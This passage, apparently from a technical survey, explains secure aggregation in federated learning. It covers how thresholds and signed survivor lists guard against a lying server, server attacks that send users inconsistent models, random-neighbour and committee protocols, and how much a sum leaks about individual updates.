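A server that lies about who has dropped out can break a threshold chosen for a curious server. For each other user, an honest user reveals a share of either that user's private seed or that user's mask key, and relies on the server to know which one to send. Suppose a cohort of 100 contains 20 colluders and the threshold t is 21, the lowest value that works against a curious server. All 100 users upload. The server tells user 1 that user 100 has dropped out, and tells user 2 that user 100 is still present.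 User 1 sends a share of user 100's mask key, and user 2 sends a share of the private seed. The 20 colluders add their own shares of both. The server now has 21 shares of each secret, so it can remove every mask from user 100's upload and read the model. With a few more false lists, it can do the same to every honest user in the same round.

To prevent this, t has to be high enough that the server runs out of honest users. The colluders hold T shares of each secret, so the server needs t − T honest users to send one kind of share and another t − T to send the other. There are only N − T honest users, so the attack fails if 2(t − T) > N − T, which is the same as

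2t > N + T.

With 100 users and 20 colluders, t must be at least 61. The server would then need 82 honest users, but there are only 80.

### The signed survivor list

The higher threshold keeps the server from rebuilding both secrets of one user, but the server could still reduce the number of models in the sum by giving every honest user a different list of surviving users. With t = 61, an honest user accepts a list that leaves out up to 39 people. If each list leaves out 39 honest users, the 80 honest users together send the server 80 × 39 = 3,120 shares of mask keys. Combined with the colluders' shares, 41 of these are enough to rebuild one key. The server can therefore treat 76 honest users as dropouts, although no single list leaves out more than 39. The coalition learns the sum of the remaining four honest models instead of the sum of at least 41.

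SecAgg prevents this with a consistency check, an extra exchange between the upload and the recovery:

1. The server sends the list of survivors to every user whose upload arrived.
2. Each user checks that the list has at least t names, signs it and returns the signature.
3. The server collects at least t signatures and forwards them.
4. Each user checks that at least t people signed exactly the list that they received, and only then sends any recovery shares.

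The server cannot forge signatures, so two conflicting lists would each need t genuine ones. Honest users sign only one list, but colluders can sign both, so the two lists can collect at most (N − T) + 2T = N + T signatures. If 2t > N + T, only one list can reach t. In the example, two lists would need 122 signatures, but the users can supply at most 120. All honest users who release shares then do so for the same list, and at least t − T of the people on it are honest.

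The server can still tell everyone the same lie, for example that user 7 has dropped out. User 7's model is then left out of the sum, but its private mask still hides it. Bonawitz and colleagues' theorem for malicious servers allows the server to choose the honest users whose models go into the sum, as long as there are at least t − T of them.

The server can make that choice after seeing the masked uploads, which complicates the proof. The simulator has to produce fake uploads before it knows whose models will count, and later make them fit the right sum. Bonawitz and colleagues solve this by treating a hash function as a random oracle, an ideal source of random numbers whose outputs the simulator can set afterwards. The theorem for a curious server does not need this assumption.

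The theorem covers only privacy, so a malicious server can still make any round fail by withholding messages, and a malicious user can do the same by sending bad shares. The 2017 timings leave out the signatures and the consistency check, which Bonawitz and colleagues expected to add only slight overhead. If a signature takes 64 bytes, each user in a cohort of 1,000 downloads at most 64 kilobytes of signatures, compared with several megabytes for a masked model with a million parameters.

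The check needs adapting for protocols in which each user exchanges masks with only some of the others. Bonawitz and colleagues warned that a malicious server could use its knowledge of who shares masks with whom to choose the dropouts. If it declares that everyone who shares masks with one user has dropped out, it can rebuild every pairwise mask on that user's upload.

Rajabi and Toorani include a countermeasure in the version of their protocol for brain recordings that is designed for a malicious server. The server first commits to the full list of public keys with a Merkle tree, a structure of hashes that represents a long list with one short value and lets the server prove that a given key is on the list. Users then exchange signed statements about who is included, and they stop if anyone appears as both active and dropped. A user releases recovery shares only after a minimum number of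 neighbours have acknowledged the round. The counting argument therefore applies to a handful of neighbours instead of the whole cohort, and many of those neighbours may by chance be colluders.

### What the higher threshold costs in dropouts

The server needs t answers to finish a round, so t can be at most N − D. Together with 2t > N + T this gives 2(N − D) > N + T, or

T + 2D < N.

Against a curious server the condition was T + D < N. Each additional dropout now costs two colluders instead of one. For a cohort of 100:

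| Colluders T | Dropouts allowed, curious server | Dropouts allowed, lying server | Threshold t, lying server | Honest models in the sum, lying server |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99 | 49 | 51 | at least 51 |
| 10 | 89 | 44 | 56 | at least 46 |
| 20 | 79 | 39 | 61 | at least 41 |
| 33 | 66 | 33 | 67 | at least 34 |
| 50 | 49 | 24 | 76 | at least 26 |
| 70 | 29 | 14 | 86 | at least 16 |

The last column shows a benefit of the higher threshold. Since t − T is more than half of N − T, the sum always includes more than half of the honest users, whereas at the largest dropout tolerance against a curious server it might include only one honest user. If the cohort has at least two honest users, a coalition therefore cannot subtract its own models and be left with a single honest one. With five hospitals and T = 2, the group can lose one hospital instead of two, but the sum always contains at least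 two honest models.

The same limit holds for any protocol in which the server carries all the messages. If T + 2D is at least N, the server can pick two separate groups of N − D − T honest users and block all traffic between them. Each group sees N − D active participants, including the colluders, and must finish the round because the protocol has to tolerate D dropouts. The server can give the two groups different survivor lists and subtract one sum from the other. More rounds of checking among the users would not help, since each group would mistake the other's silence for dropouts. To do better, users would need a channel that the server cannot block, such as a public bulletin board.

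In LightSecAgg, the number of recovery answers U takes the place of t, so protection against a lying server requires 2U > N + T and a signed list. The fastest configuration in its 2022 measurements had N = 200 users, T = 100 and U = 140, which fails this condition because 2U is 280 and N + T is 300. A lying server could tell 40 honest users that everyone had stayed and tell 40 others that user 200 had dropped out. Each group's answers, together with those of the 100 colluders, would give the server the 140 it needs to recover a sum. The difference between the two sums is user 200's model. The LightSecAgg proof covers a server that announces one list, so this attack does not contradict it. With U = 140, the protocol could withstand at most 79 colluders if the server lied, even with signatures.

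### The thresholds in the 2017 paper

Bonawitz and colleagues summarise how to choose t for three kinds of attacker. The last two columns add the figures for a cohort of 100.

| Attacker | Minimum threshold t | Minimum inputs in the sum | t for N = 100 | Inputs for N = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users only | 1 | t | 1 | 1 |
| Server only | ⌊N/2⌋ + 1 | t | 51 | 51 |
| Server and users together | ⌊2N/3⌋ + 1 | t − number of colluders | 67 | 34 |

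The brackets mean rounding down. In the first row, t can be as low as 1 because users who collude without the server learn nothing from the protocol, whatever the threshold. With t = 1, the server could receive a sum that contains only one user's model, so this setting makes sense only if users trust the server. The second row is the condition 2t > N + T with T = 0.

The third row assumes that fewer than a third of the users collude, or at most 33 of 100. Then 2 × 67 = 134 is just above 100 + 33 = 133. With 34 colluders, the two sides are equal and the server can obtain t signatures on two lists. The row also allows 33 dropouts, but a designer can choose other values of T and D that satisfy T + 2D < N. If a phone system needs to survive only 10 dropouts per 100, it can set t = 90 and withstand up to 79 colluders who help a lying server.

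"Minimum inputs in the sum" is the smallest number of models that can hide one another. It is t minus the number of users colluding with the server, because honest users refuse lists shorter than t.

### Sending each user a different model

The consistency check ensures that users agree on who is in the sum, but it does not check what they trained. Each user computes a local model from parameters the server sent, so a malicious server has indirect control over the inputs to secure aggregation. In *Eluding Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning via Model Inconsistency*, Pasquini, Francati and Ateniese (2021) use this control in an attack they call gradient suppression.

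The server sends the real model to one target user and sends all the other users a model whose gradient is zero for any training data. It can easily build such a model from neurons that pass on a result only if it is positive. If a neuron has weights of zero and a bias of −1, its result is −1 for every input, so it always outputs zero. A small change in its weights would leave the output at zero, so the gradient is also zero. In a simple network, the server only needs to disable the first layer this way and make sure that no later bias is positive, because the later layers then receive only zeros and produce no gradient for their weights either. In many modern networks, the server can instead set the scale and shift of the normalisation layers to zero.

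In the three-user example, suppose the server targets user 3, whose value is 2. Users 1 and 2 would normally contribute 3 and 5, but the altered model makes them both contribute 0. They mask these zeros correctly, the masks cancel, and the server receives 0 + 0 + 2 = 2.

The bias of the last layer usually still has a nonzero gradient, because that layer rarely has the on-off behaviour of the others. In a common image network, this affects about a thousand of some 25 million parameters, and the server can ignore them or design the model without that bias.

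The attack also works with FedAvg. A user whose gradient is always zero returns the altered parameters unchanged after several training steps. With N users, the sum is N − 1 copies of a model the server wrote, plus the target's trained model, so the server subtracts the copies to get the target's model.

The attack works regardless of cohort size or the threshold T, even with one million users or no colluders. It also works against a perfect protocol, which Pasquini and colleagues represent as a trusted party that adds the inputs and reveals only the total. The security proofs remain correct, because they establish only that the coalition learns nothing beyond the sum, and here the sum is the target's update. The proofs take the honest users' inputs as given, but in federated learning the server helps to determine them.

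Isolating an update this way takes only arithmetic, so it needs little experimental support. Reconstructing training data from the update is a separate step, which Pasquini and colleagues demonstrate on a few images using an existing gradient inversion method. The server can learn as much from the isolated update as it could without secure aggregation. A malicious server can also send the target a model designed to leak the target's data.

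Gradient suppression exposes one user per round, and the server can alternate it with honest rounds. The target sees an ordinary model, but the attack is easy for the other users to notice because they get an all-zero gradient, which almost never happens in normal training. To make the attack less obvious, the server can send the others a well-trained model, which produces small gradients, and send the target an untrained one, which produces large gradients. The sum is then mostly the target's update, with some noise from the others.

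### Looking for one photograph

Pasquini and colleagues also designed an attack that is much harder to notice, the canary gradient, which reveals whether the target's batch contains a particular photograph. The server trains a small part of the network to activate only on that photograph and sends this model to the target. It sends the other users the same model, but with two parameters in that part set to zero so that their gradients for these parameters are always zero. Those two entries in the sum therefore come from the target alone. If they are not zero, the photograph was probably in the batch.

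The detector was tested on ResNet20, an image network in which the two parameters are about 0.0007% of the total. The server needs other images to train the detector, so the tests used three public image collections in six combinations, with users' data from one collection and the server's from another. Each combination used 50 randomly chosen target photographs, and the gradient was checked for batches with and without each photograph.

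The detector never missed a photograph that was present, but it sometimes raised false alarms, usually because of similar-looking pictures. Overall accuracy was about 99% for batches of up to 128 images and stayed above 96% in the worst case. These figures are for the target's gradient alone, since adding zeros from the other users would not change it. The main experiment used FedSGD, and a further test showed that the attack also works with FedAvg.

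The server can target several users at once by giving each of them a different pair of parameters. It can also train the detector to react to a type of image, such as red cars. A user who looks for suspicious zeros would not find this attack, because gradients naturally contain many zeros late in training.

### Checking that everyone has the same model

The most direct defence is for users to compare models before they upload anything. Each user computes a hash of the model, a short fingerprint that changes if any parameter changes. The user signs the hash, sends it to the others through the server, and stops if the hashes differ. Without the signatures, the server could replace every hash with the one its recipient expects.

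In SecAgg's protection against a malicious server, users already sign their public keys at the start of a round. They can include the model's hash in the signed message, so comparing hashes need not add an exchange. If users stopped the round at the first mismatch, one malicious user could block training. If each user instead continues once t users have signed the same hash, the counting argument from the survivor lists applies again. With 2t > N + T, only one model's hash can receive t signatures, so all the honest users who upload have trained the same model.

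Users must compare models before they upload their masked updates. If they compared models only during the recovery, the t users with the altered model would agree with one another and release shares for a list that includes the target. The target would notice the mismatch, but its masked update would already be on the server.

Protocols that reuse one setup for many rounds have no such exchange to build on, so they need an extra round of messages for the comparison. Pasquini and colleagues point out that this is a drawback with phones, which may go offline at any time.

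Another proposed defence does not require users to compare models. Each pair of users normally expands a shared seed into a mask, but here they compute the mask from both the seed and the model, so the masks cancel only if both users have the same model. In the suppression example, user 1 might add 14 where user 3 subtracts 5, and user 2 might add 6 where user 3 subtracts 11. This leaves 9 and −5 uncancelled, so the server gets 0 + 0 + 2 + 9 − 5 = 6 and cannot tell how much of this comes from leftover masks. The defence adds little overhead and no extra exchanges, but users do not find out that the server attacked them.

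This method relies on masks that pairs of users share, so it does not carry over directly to LightSecAgg, where each user has a separate mask. Asynchronous training is harder still because its buffer combines updates from different versions of the model by design, so a mix of versions in one sum is not evidence of an attack. In 2021, Pasquini and colleagues considered an efficient solution for this setting an open problem.

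Random noise is a weaker defence. If the server is supposed to add noise to the total, a malicious server can leave it out. Noise that users add themselves helps but reduces accuracy. Even then, the server can link each update to its user, and colluding users can omit their share of the noise.

### What newer protocols do about it

Many secure aggregation protocols leave defense against this attack to the surrounding system. *ACORN* (Bell, Gascón and colleagues, 2023) proves its protocols secure assuming that the server does not send inconsistent models, and notes that users can check this by comparing hashes. *RLSA-PFL* (Sultan, Bo and colleagues, 2025) reports in its comparison that SecAgg, SecAgg+ and FastSecAgg do not detect the attack, but Flamingo does. Flamingo uses one setup for all of training and relies on a group of helpers to remove the masks.

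Sultan and colleagues' RLSA-PFL protocol places several intermediate servers between the users and the main server. After each round, the main server sends the new model directly to the users. It also computes a message authentication code, a short value that depends on the model and a secret number, and sends it to the users through the intermediate servers. Each user checks that the code fits the model and that all the intermediate servers delivered the same code, and stops taking part if either check fails. These checks work if at least one intermediate server and two users are honest.

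Sultan and colleagues measured the computing time with 1,000 users, ten intermediate servers, no dropouts and models of 50,000 parameters:

| Party | Curious servers | Malicious servers |
|---|---|---|
| User | 8 milliseconds | 49 milliseconds |
| Main server | 56 milliseconds | 90 milliseconds |
| Each intermediate server | 52 milliseconds | 2.5 seconds |

Checking the model took each user less than 4 milliseconds in both versions. Communication is the larger burden, and these times leave it out. Each user uploads a masked copy of the model to every intermediate server and to the main server, so with ten intermediate servers each user makes eleven uploads. Sultan and colleagues describe the user's communication as proportional to the model's length, which is true only because they hold the number of servers fixed. As described, the codes go only to users who were active in the round just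 finished. This suits a stable group of organisations better than phones, where most users in the next round were not in the previous one.

Other recent protocols also spread trust over several servers. In *Harnessing Sparsification in Federated Learning* (2025), three servers each compute the new model and exchange hashes of it, and the protocol stops if the hashes differ. *PRoVeFL* (2026) considers servers that may send incorrect models to the clients, and assumes that at least one server is honest. Both replace a limit on colluding users with an assumption that the servers have separate operators, which a company running its own training system may find hard to meet.

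*NOMAI* (Sun, Sadia and Roy Chowdhury, 2026) keeps a single server but has small committees of users compute the gradient jointly from shares of the model and of other people's data, without seeing either. The model stays secret from all users, so they cannot compare hashes of it. For one training step on handwritten digits, each user needs less than 350 milliseconds of computation against curious parties, and less than 700 with all the protections against malicious ones, including checks on users' contributions. The protocol requires an honest majority.

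### The same altered model for everyone

Users cannot detect a harmful model by comparing what they received if the server sends the same model to all of them. The canary attack is weaker in this case, because the server would learn that somebody's batch contained the photograph, but not whose. A harmful model can do more than this. *No More Guessing* (2026) describes a gradient inversion attack in which the server changes only the model's parameters, not its architecture. The attack assumes that clients apply the parameters they receive without checking them.

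Users can detect such a model only if they know what the correct one would be. *Verifiable Secure Aggregation via Dual Servers with Linear Tags in Federated Learning* (2026) lists the threat of a dishonest server using crafted results to extract private data. Its scheme attaches verification tags to the users' updates so that the users can check the total.

*EIFL* (2026) checks the server's total using inner products, each of which reduces a whole model to a single number. The server must first present its total, which determines a vector. Each client takes the inner product of its update with this vector, and the results must add up to the inner product of the total with the same vector. The paper proves that a server with realistic computing power has only a negligible probability of passing this check with a false total.

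Pasquini and colleagues note that verifying the sum is meaningless if the server then computes the new model by itself, since it can report the correct sum and still send out any parameters. Users have to apply the verified sum to the previous model themselves. A group of hospitals that takes part in every round can do this, but a phone that joins for the first time has no previous model, so it can only compare what it received with what the other phones received. Even the hospitals need some other reason to trust the first model, because there is no earlier sum to check it against.

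## Thresholds that hold only with high probability

A cohort of 10,000 phones is too large for SecAgg, because every user shares secrets with every other user. The server would relay about 100 million encrypted packets before anyone uploaded a model. If 5% of the users then dropped out, the server would have to generate about 4.75 million pairwise masks. The 2017 prototype took 2 milliseconds per mask for a small model. At that speed, the masks alone would take more than two and a half hours per round.

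Larger systems therefore have each user share secrets with only a few others, or hand the unmasking to a small committee. SecAgg's guarantee holds for every possible set of T colluders, but these designs protect a user only if not too many colluders end up in the small group that user relies on. Most of these designs choose the group at random to make that likely.

### A few random neighbours

*Secure Single-Server Vector Aggregation with (Poly)Logarithmic Overhead* (Bell, Bonawitz and colleagues, 2020) introduced SecAgg+, in which each user exchanges pairwise masks and shares only with k neighbours. The reconstruction threshold t applies to these neighbours instead of the whole cohort. The rest of the protocol works as in SecAgg.

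*FED-χ²* (2021) describes how the server chooses each user's neighbours. The server starts from a fixed pattern, roughly a circle in which each position is linked to the nearest ones, and then assigns users to positions at random. Each user's neighbours are therefore a random sample of the cohort. *Communication-Computation Efficient Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2020), which was designed independently of SecAgg+, uses a random graph that links each pair of users with a fixed probability. The number of keys and shares each user sends grows with √(N log N), compared with log N in SecAgg+.

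Colluders can break this arrangement in two ways. If t of a user's neighbours collude, they can rebuild both of that user's secrets and, with the server's help, read that user's model. Colluders can also split the honest users into groups that share no masks with each other. Suppose six users form a ring, each sharing a mask with the next, and users 3 and 6 collude with the server. The coalition knows every mask that involves user 3 or user 6. The only masks it doesn't know are the one between users 1 and 2 and the one between users 4 and 5, so it learns the sum of each pair's models separately. This cannot happen in SecAgg, where every two honest users share a mask.

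### How likely a bad draw is

Suppose M of the N − 1 other users collude. The chance that exactly x of a user's k neighbours are colluders is

Pr[X = x] = C(M, x) · C(N − 1 − M, k − x) / C(N − 1, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a. This is the hypergeometric distribution, which describes draws from a fixed group without putting anyone back. The chance that t or more neighbours collude is the sum of these terms from x = t to x = k, called the tail.

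In a cohort of 10,000 with 500 colluders, 40 neighbours per user and t = 21, a user has two colluding neighbours on average. The chance of having at least 21 is about 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁷. The chance that any of the 9,500 honest users has that many is at most 9,500 times as large, or 1.6 × 10⁻¹³. Designers often aim for a failure probability below 2⁻⁴⁰, which is about 9 × 10⁻¹³, so 40 neighbours are enough here against a curious server. At a dropout rate of 5%, the chance that fewer than 21 of a user's neighbours remain is also negligible.

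With the same 40 neighbours and t = 21, the protection weakens quickly as the number of colluders grows:

| Colluders in the cohort | Chance that one given user is exposed | Chance that any honest user is exposed in a round (at most) |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 1.6 × 10⁻¹³ |
| 10% | 1.7 × 10⁻¹¹ | 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 20% | 4.8 × 10⁻⁶ | 4% |

The server draws new neighbours every round, so these risks accumulate. At 10%, the total risk over 3,000 rounds is still below one in 2,000, but at 20%, more than 100 of those rounds would expose at least one user.

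Karthikeyan and Polychroniadou use a simpler bound on the tail. If a fraction η of the users collude, then

Pr[X ≥ (η + d) · k] ≤ e^(−2d²k).

In the example, η is 0.05 and t/k is 0.525, so d is 0.475 and the bound is 1.4 × 10⁻⁸. This is almost a billion times the true value, and a designer who relied on it would choose nearly 90 neighbours instead of 40. The bound still shows how k must grow with N. The probability shrinks exponentially with k, while the number of users it has to cover grows in proportion to N, so k needs to grow only with the logarithm of N. According to Bell and colleagues, the version for a curious server can handle a billion users with the same overhead per user that SecAgg has with a thousand.

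All of this assumes that the colluders are fixed before the server draws the neighbours. An attacker who could compromise phones afterwards would need only 21 of the 10,000 to read a particular user's model, compared with 5,001 in SecAgg with t = 5,001. SecAgg+ does not protect against such an adaptive attacker, meaning one who can choose victims during the protocol.

### Three percent of the cohort

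Bell and colleagues also give figures for a more dangerous server, in a setting they call semi-malicious. According to *Flamingo* (Ma, Woods and colleagues, 2023), this server must follow the rules while it distributes the users' public keys, unless a trusted directory distributes them, but it can lie afterwards. With 10,000 users, of whom up to 5% collude and up to 5% drop out, each user needs to communicate with only 3% of the others, or about 300. Each user's model is then summed with at least 5,000 others.

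The server's lying explains much of the difference between 40 and 300 neighbours. In SecAgg, t signatures from the whole cohort ensure that all honest users unmask the same list of survivors. In SecAgg+, users compare lists only with their neighbours, so the server can give different lists to different parts of the network. SecAgg+ therefore guarantees only that each honest model enters at most one sum, and that this sum includes at least a fraction α of the other honest models. If α is below one half, the server may obtain two sums over separate groups. Ma and colleagues calculate that this happens with 5,000 users when 20% collude and 20% drop out. It cannot happen with the figures for 10,000 users, because each sum would include more than 5,000 honest models, and two separate sums of that size would need more honest users than there are.

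The saving remains large with 300 neighbours. If 5% of the 10,000 users drop out, the server generates about 152,000 masks, which takes 5 minutes at the 2017 speed, instead of 4.76 million. Tolerating more colluders also adds little communication for users, because the secrets they exchange are short. In the ACORN paper by Bell and colleagues, an unprotected upload takes 705 kilobytes with 1,000 users and about 262,000 parameters. SecAgg+ takes 1,030 kilobytes if 5% may collude and 5% may drop out, and 1,062 kilobytes if both limits are 33%.

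### Colluders who choose and dropouts who do not

Kadhe and colleagues prove that FastSecAgg stays private when the server colludes with any set of up to T users, even an adaptively chosen one. They guarantee that the server can recover the sum only if the users who drop out are a random set of up to D. Both limits are around 10% of the cohort in their main setting. They argue that an attacker will choose the most damaging coalition, for example by running fake users, whereas phones drop out because of bad connections. If more than D users drop out, or an attacker arranges the dropouts, the server may fail to compute the sum but learns nothing extra.

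The construction places the shares on a grid, for instance 10 by 13 for 130 users, and whether the server can recover the sum depends on which users drop out. Suppose each row and each column can repair two missing shares by itself. If 13 random users drop out, hardly any row or column is missing more than two shares, and repairs in the rows usually make the remaining columns repairable. But if nine users in a 3-by-3 block drop out, each of their rows and columns is missing three shares, and the server cannot recover the sum. In the worst case, this arrangement therefore tolerates only eight dropouts. Giving up the worst-case guarantee allows Kadhe and colleagues to use a fast Fourier transform, which cuts the server's computation per parameter to the order of log N.

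Turbo-Aggregate guarantees neither its collusion threshold nor its dropout tolerance in the worst case. It divides the N users at random into small groups, and each group passes protected running totals to the next. So and colleagues prove that the protocol withstands almost N/2 colluders and a dropout rate of almost 50%, each with a probability that approaches 1 as N grows. Privacy depends on the number of colluders in each group. Every user in a group holds two of the coded pieces of each model from the previous group, and the masked model can be rebuilt from as many pieces as the group has members. Half of one group, together with the server, can therefore read the models of the group before it.

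The paper's group-size formula gives about 14 users per group when N = 1,000, 10% of the users collude and 10% drop out. The 100 colluders average 1.4 per group, but seven in the same group are enough to break the privacy guarantee. By the hypergeometric formula, the chance that some group has seven or more is about 1% per round, so an attacker who waits a few hundred rounds will probably see this happen. An attacker who can choose colluders after seeing the groups needs seven in total. If 40% of the cohort may collude, the formula gives groups of about 340 users, so the N/2 figure applies to very large cohorts.

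As in the worst-case protocols, tolerating more dropouts means tolerating fewer colluders. If users send twice as many extra coded pieces, Turbo-Aggregate withstands dropout rates of up to two thirds, but fewer than a third of the users may collude. The guarantee covers only individual models, as So and colleagues point out. If the server colludes with one user in the tenth group, it can learn the total of the first eight groups. In their modified version, which hides these partial totals, users draw their own masks and a second random grouping recovers the sum of the masks.

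### Committees

Users in SecAgg+ still have to stay online for several exchanges. *Willow* (Bell-Clark, Gascón and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem with an example in which ten users arrive per second. Gathering 10,000 users then takes over 15 minutes, and the first arrivals may have left by the end. If a small committee does the unmasking, everyone else can send one message and leave.

In Flamingo, users still hide their models with a private mask and with pairwise masks shared with a few neighbours. Each user encrypts the seeds for both and attaches them to the upload. The committee members, called decryptors, then help the server recover either a user's private seed or the pairwise seeds, but never both. In tests by Ma and colleagues, ten summations took a third as long as with SecAgg+. A neural network that recognises handwritten characters reached the same accuracy in about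 40 minutes instead of three and a half hours.

Like OPA, Willow has no pairwise masks, and its committee helps the server recover only the sum of the short keys that hide the models. Li, Lin and colleagues designed LERNA for training that repeatedly uses the same group of clients, who share their keys once and reuse that setup in every later round.

Collusion now matters mainly inside the committee of decryptors. Bell-Clark and colleagues allow all but one of the ordinary users to collude with the server, provided that fewer than half of the decryptors do. They used 100 decryptors in their experiments, so at most 49 can be corrupt, regardless of the number of users. They write that the committee survives (1 − γ)c + 1 dropouts, where c is its size and γ the corrupt fraction. The "+ 1" must be a slip for "− 1". With 49 corrupt decryptors and 52 dropouts, only 48 decryptors would remain, and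 if 48 were enough to decrypt, the 49 colluders could decrypt on their own.

Ma and colleagues set a stricter limit for Flamingo, where colluders and dropouts together must make up less than a third of the decryptors. Before helping the server, decryptors sign the list of survivors and wait for matching signatures from two thirds of the committee. With 60 decryptors, two conflicting lists would need 80 signatures. If 19 colluders sign both lists and the 41 honest decryptors sign one each, there are only 79. If the colluders refuse to sign, at least 40 honest decryptors must remain to reach the two-thirds threshold.

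Privacy in Flamingo also depends slightly on the ordinary users, because a user whose neighbours all collude has no secret pairwise masks left. The decryptors therefore check that the network of surviving users is connected and that each user has enough surviving neighbours. If 5% of the population colludes, the chance that all of a user's ten neighbours collude is below 2⁻⁴⁰.

Karthikeyan and Polychroniadou's OPA has the same one-third limit, but its committee can change every round and each member sends only one message. It replaces the exchange of signatures with a higher reconstruction threshold, which must meet the earlier condition 2t > N + T, applied to the committee instead of the cohort. Each user also ties the encrypted shares to the current model and round, so the server cannot reuse them with the committee for another model or round.

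The hypergeometric formula also gives the chance that a random committee is bad. Suppose a system draws 60 decryptors from a million phones. If 5% of the phones collude, the chance that the committee includes 20 or more colluders is about 6 × 10⁻¹². At 10% it is about 8 × 10⁻⁷, and at 20% it is just over 1%. Dropouts count toward the same limit. If 5% of the phones collude and another 10% drop out, 20 or more decryptors will be colluders or dropouts in about 3 of every 10,000 rounds. A real system would need a larger committee or a longer waiting time.

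A bad neighbourhood in SecAgg+ exposes one user, but a bad committee can expose everyone whose model it helped to unmask. Flamingo keeps the same committee for several rounds before the decryptors transfer their key shares to a new one. It therefore has fewer chances to draw a bad committee than OPA with a new committee every round, but a bad committee can expose users over several rounds instead of one.

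### Who picks the committee

These probabilities do not apply if the attacker picks the committee members. In Flamingo, all users and the server receive the same random seed from a trusted public source, and everyone can compute the list of decryptors from it. The server cannot influence the choice, but the list is public in advance. Flamingo assumes that the set of colluders is fixed independently of the protocol. Without that assumption, an attacker could read the list and target those phones, and corrupting 20 of them would be enough to void the guarantee for a committee of 60.

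Bell-Clark and colleagues place no conditions on how a system selects Willow's decryptors, as long as most of them are honest. Three institutions or a single second server could fill the role. The threshold is then a worst-case bound on corruption among the chosen members, and a company that picks its own devices as decryptors meets it only nominally.

In DisAgg, committee members add up shares of users' models, and the server picks the members at random from the cohort. Mehmood and colleagues assume that the server does this honestly and recommend a public random source if it might not. They use the hypergeometric formula to choose two thresholds, t_c and t_r, so that the chance that t_c or more members collude and the chance that fewer than t_r remain are each below 2⁻⁴⁰. Users cut their models into t_r − t_c pieces, a number that corresponds to U − T in LightSecAgg. Because the members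 hold shares of models rather than masks, t_r colluding members could read everyone's model without the server.

The largest DisAgg example appears to break these rules. It has a million users, 1,607 committee members and models cut into 1,331 pieces, so t_r must be above 1,331. But the comparison assumes that 20% of the users drop out, which leaves 1,286 committee members on average. Tolerating this dropout rate would require either a larger committee or fewer pieces, and with fewer pieces each member would download more than the reported 12 gigabytes.

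Committees can also help against colluders who try to spoil the result. *Armadillo* (Ma, Guo and colleagues, 2025) has users prove that they computed their messages correctly, so malicious users can distort the sum only by submitting false models within an allowed range. A round takes three exchanges, compared with more than ten in an earlier protocol with the same property. Colluders and dropouts together must make up less than a third of the cohort and less than a third of the committee, which the system samples from the whole population during setup. The privacy proof covers only an honest-but-curious server.

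Researchers disagree somewhat about how well the recent one-message designs protect against a malicious server. Karthikeyan and Polychroniadou claim security against one, though it may still make the round fail. According to the abstract of TACITA, a protocol in a news listing from the International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR, 2025), both OPA and Willow let the server manipulate what goes into the sum. TACITA prevents this with a new kind of signature, but it needs a trusted directory of public keys.

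| Protocol | Whom T counts | Guarantee against colluders | Dropout tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| SecAgg, LightSecAgg | any users in the cohort | worst-case | worst-case, T + D < N (curious server) |
| SecAgg+ | each user's neighbours | probabilistic, for colluders fixed before the draw | random dropouts, for example 5% |
| Turbo-Aggregate | members of each group | probabilistic, just under half the cohort as N grows | random dropouts, below 50% |
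| FastSecAgg | any users in the cohort | worst-case, about 10% | random dropouts, about 10% |
| Flamingo | mainly decryptors | probabilistic, depends on the random committee and neighbours | with colluders, under a third of the committee |
| Willow | decryptors only | worst-case below half of the committee, however its members were chosen | decryptors beyond the number needed to decrypt |
| OPA | committee members | probabilistic, depends on the random committee | with colluders, under a third of the committee |
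| DisAgg | committee members | probabilistic, failure below 2⁻⁴⁰ | at least t_r members must remain |
| Armadillo | committee members and the cohort | probabilistic, depends on the random committee | with colluders, under a third of each |

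## What the sums themselves reveal

The guarantee limits only what a coalition learns beyond the sum. The sum itself can reveal a good deal about one user, even when the guarantee holds exactly, everyone follows the protocol and nobody colludes.

### How much one sum gives away

Elkordy, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *How Much Privacy Does Federated Learning with Secure Aggregation Guarantee?*, measure this leakage as the mutual information between one user's update and the sum. It equals the uncertainty about the whole sum minus the uncertainty about the sum of everyone else's updates. Suppose that H honest models go into the sum and that all users' updates follow a bell curve with the same spread. The difference is then

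½ · log₂(H / (H − 1)) bits

for each independent direction in which the updates vary. There are at most as many directions as parameters, and usually far fewer in a large network. Real updates do not follow a bell curve exactly, so the full bound has a second term, which shrinks as H and the batch size grow. For large H the first term is about 0.72/H, so twice as many honest models means half the leakage.

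Elkordy and colleagues first prove the bound for all N users. They then replace N with the number of users who neither dropped out nor colluded, because the server can subtract the colluders' updates. In the worst case that number is N − D − T. With a cohort of 100 and 30 dropouts, the first term grows with T as follows:

| Colluders T | Honest models in the sum | Leakage per direction |
|---|---|---|
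| 0 | 70 | 0.010 bits |
| 20 | 50 | 0.015 bits |
| 50 | 20 | 0.037 bits |
| 60 | 10 | 0.076 bits |
| 68 | 2 | 0.5 bits |
| 69 | 1 | no limit |

In the last row, only one honest user remains, and the coalition can read that user's model in full. In the other rows, the leakage per direction is small but adds up across directions. With 50 honest models and 1,000 directions, the leakage term comes to about 15 bits per round.

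The bound is more useful as a guide to how leakage scales than as a numerical guarantee, because its proof assumes that all users draw their data from the same distribution. One of its conditions also relies on models of training that don't cover networks with the common on-off neurons.

Elkordy and colleagues also estimated the leakage in experiments by training a neural network to estimate mutual information. They split two image collections evenly among 50 users: MNIST and CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs. With FedSGD, batches of 32 and more than 20 users in the sum, one round leaked less than 2% of the information in a user's MNIST batch and less than 5% of that in a CIFAR10 batch. They estimate that a CIFAR10 image contains 1,403 bits, so 5% of a batch would be about 2,250 bits, more than the information in one image.

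On CIFAR10, the leakage fell from about 12% to under 1% when the batch grew from 16 to 256 images. This may not mean that fewer bits leaked, because the percentage is relative to the batch, and dividing by a batch 16 times as large would turn 12% into 0.75% even if the number of leaked bits stayed the same. The FedAvg results are more convincing evidence that larger batches reduce leakage, because their percentages are relative to the user's whole dataset, whose size does not depend on the batch. With 20 users, that leakage fell from 0.8% to 0.3% over the same range of batch sizes.

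### Telling two updates apart

Many attacks aim to recover far less than an image. In a membership inference attack, the attacker tries to learn a single bit, whether a certain record was in the training data. Ngo, Östman and colleagues (2024) study a related problem in *Secure Aggregation is Not Private Against Membership Inference Attacks*, in which the server has two candidate updates for one client and tries to determine which one went into the sum.

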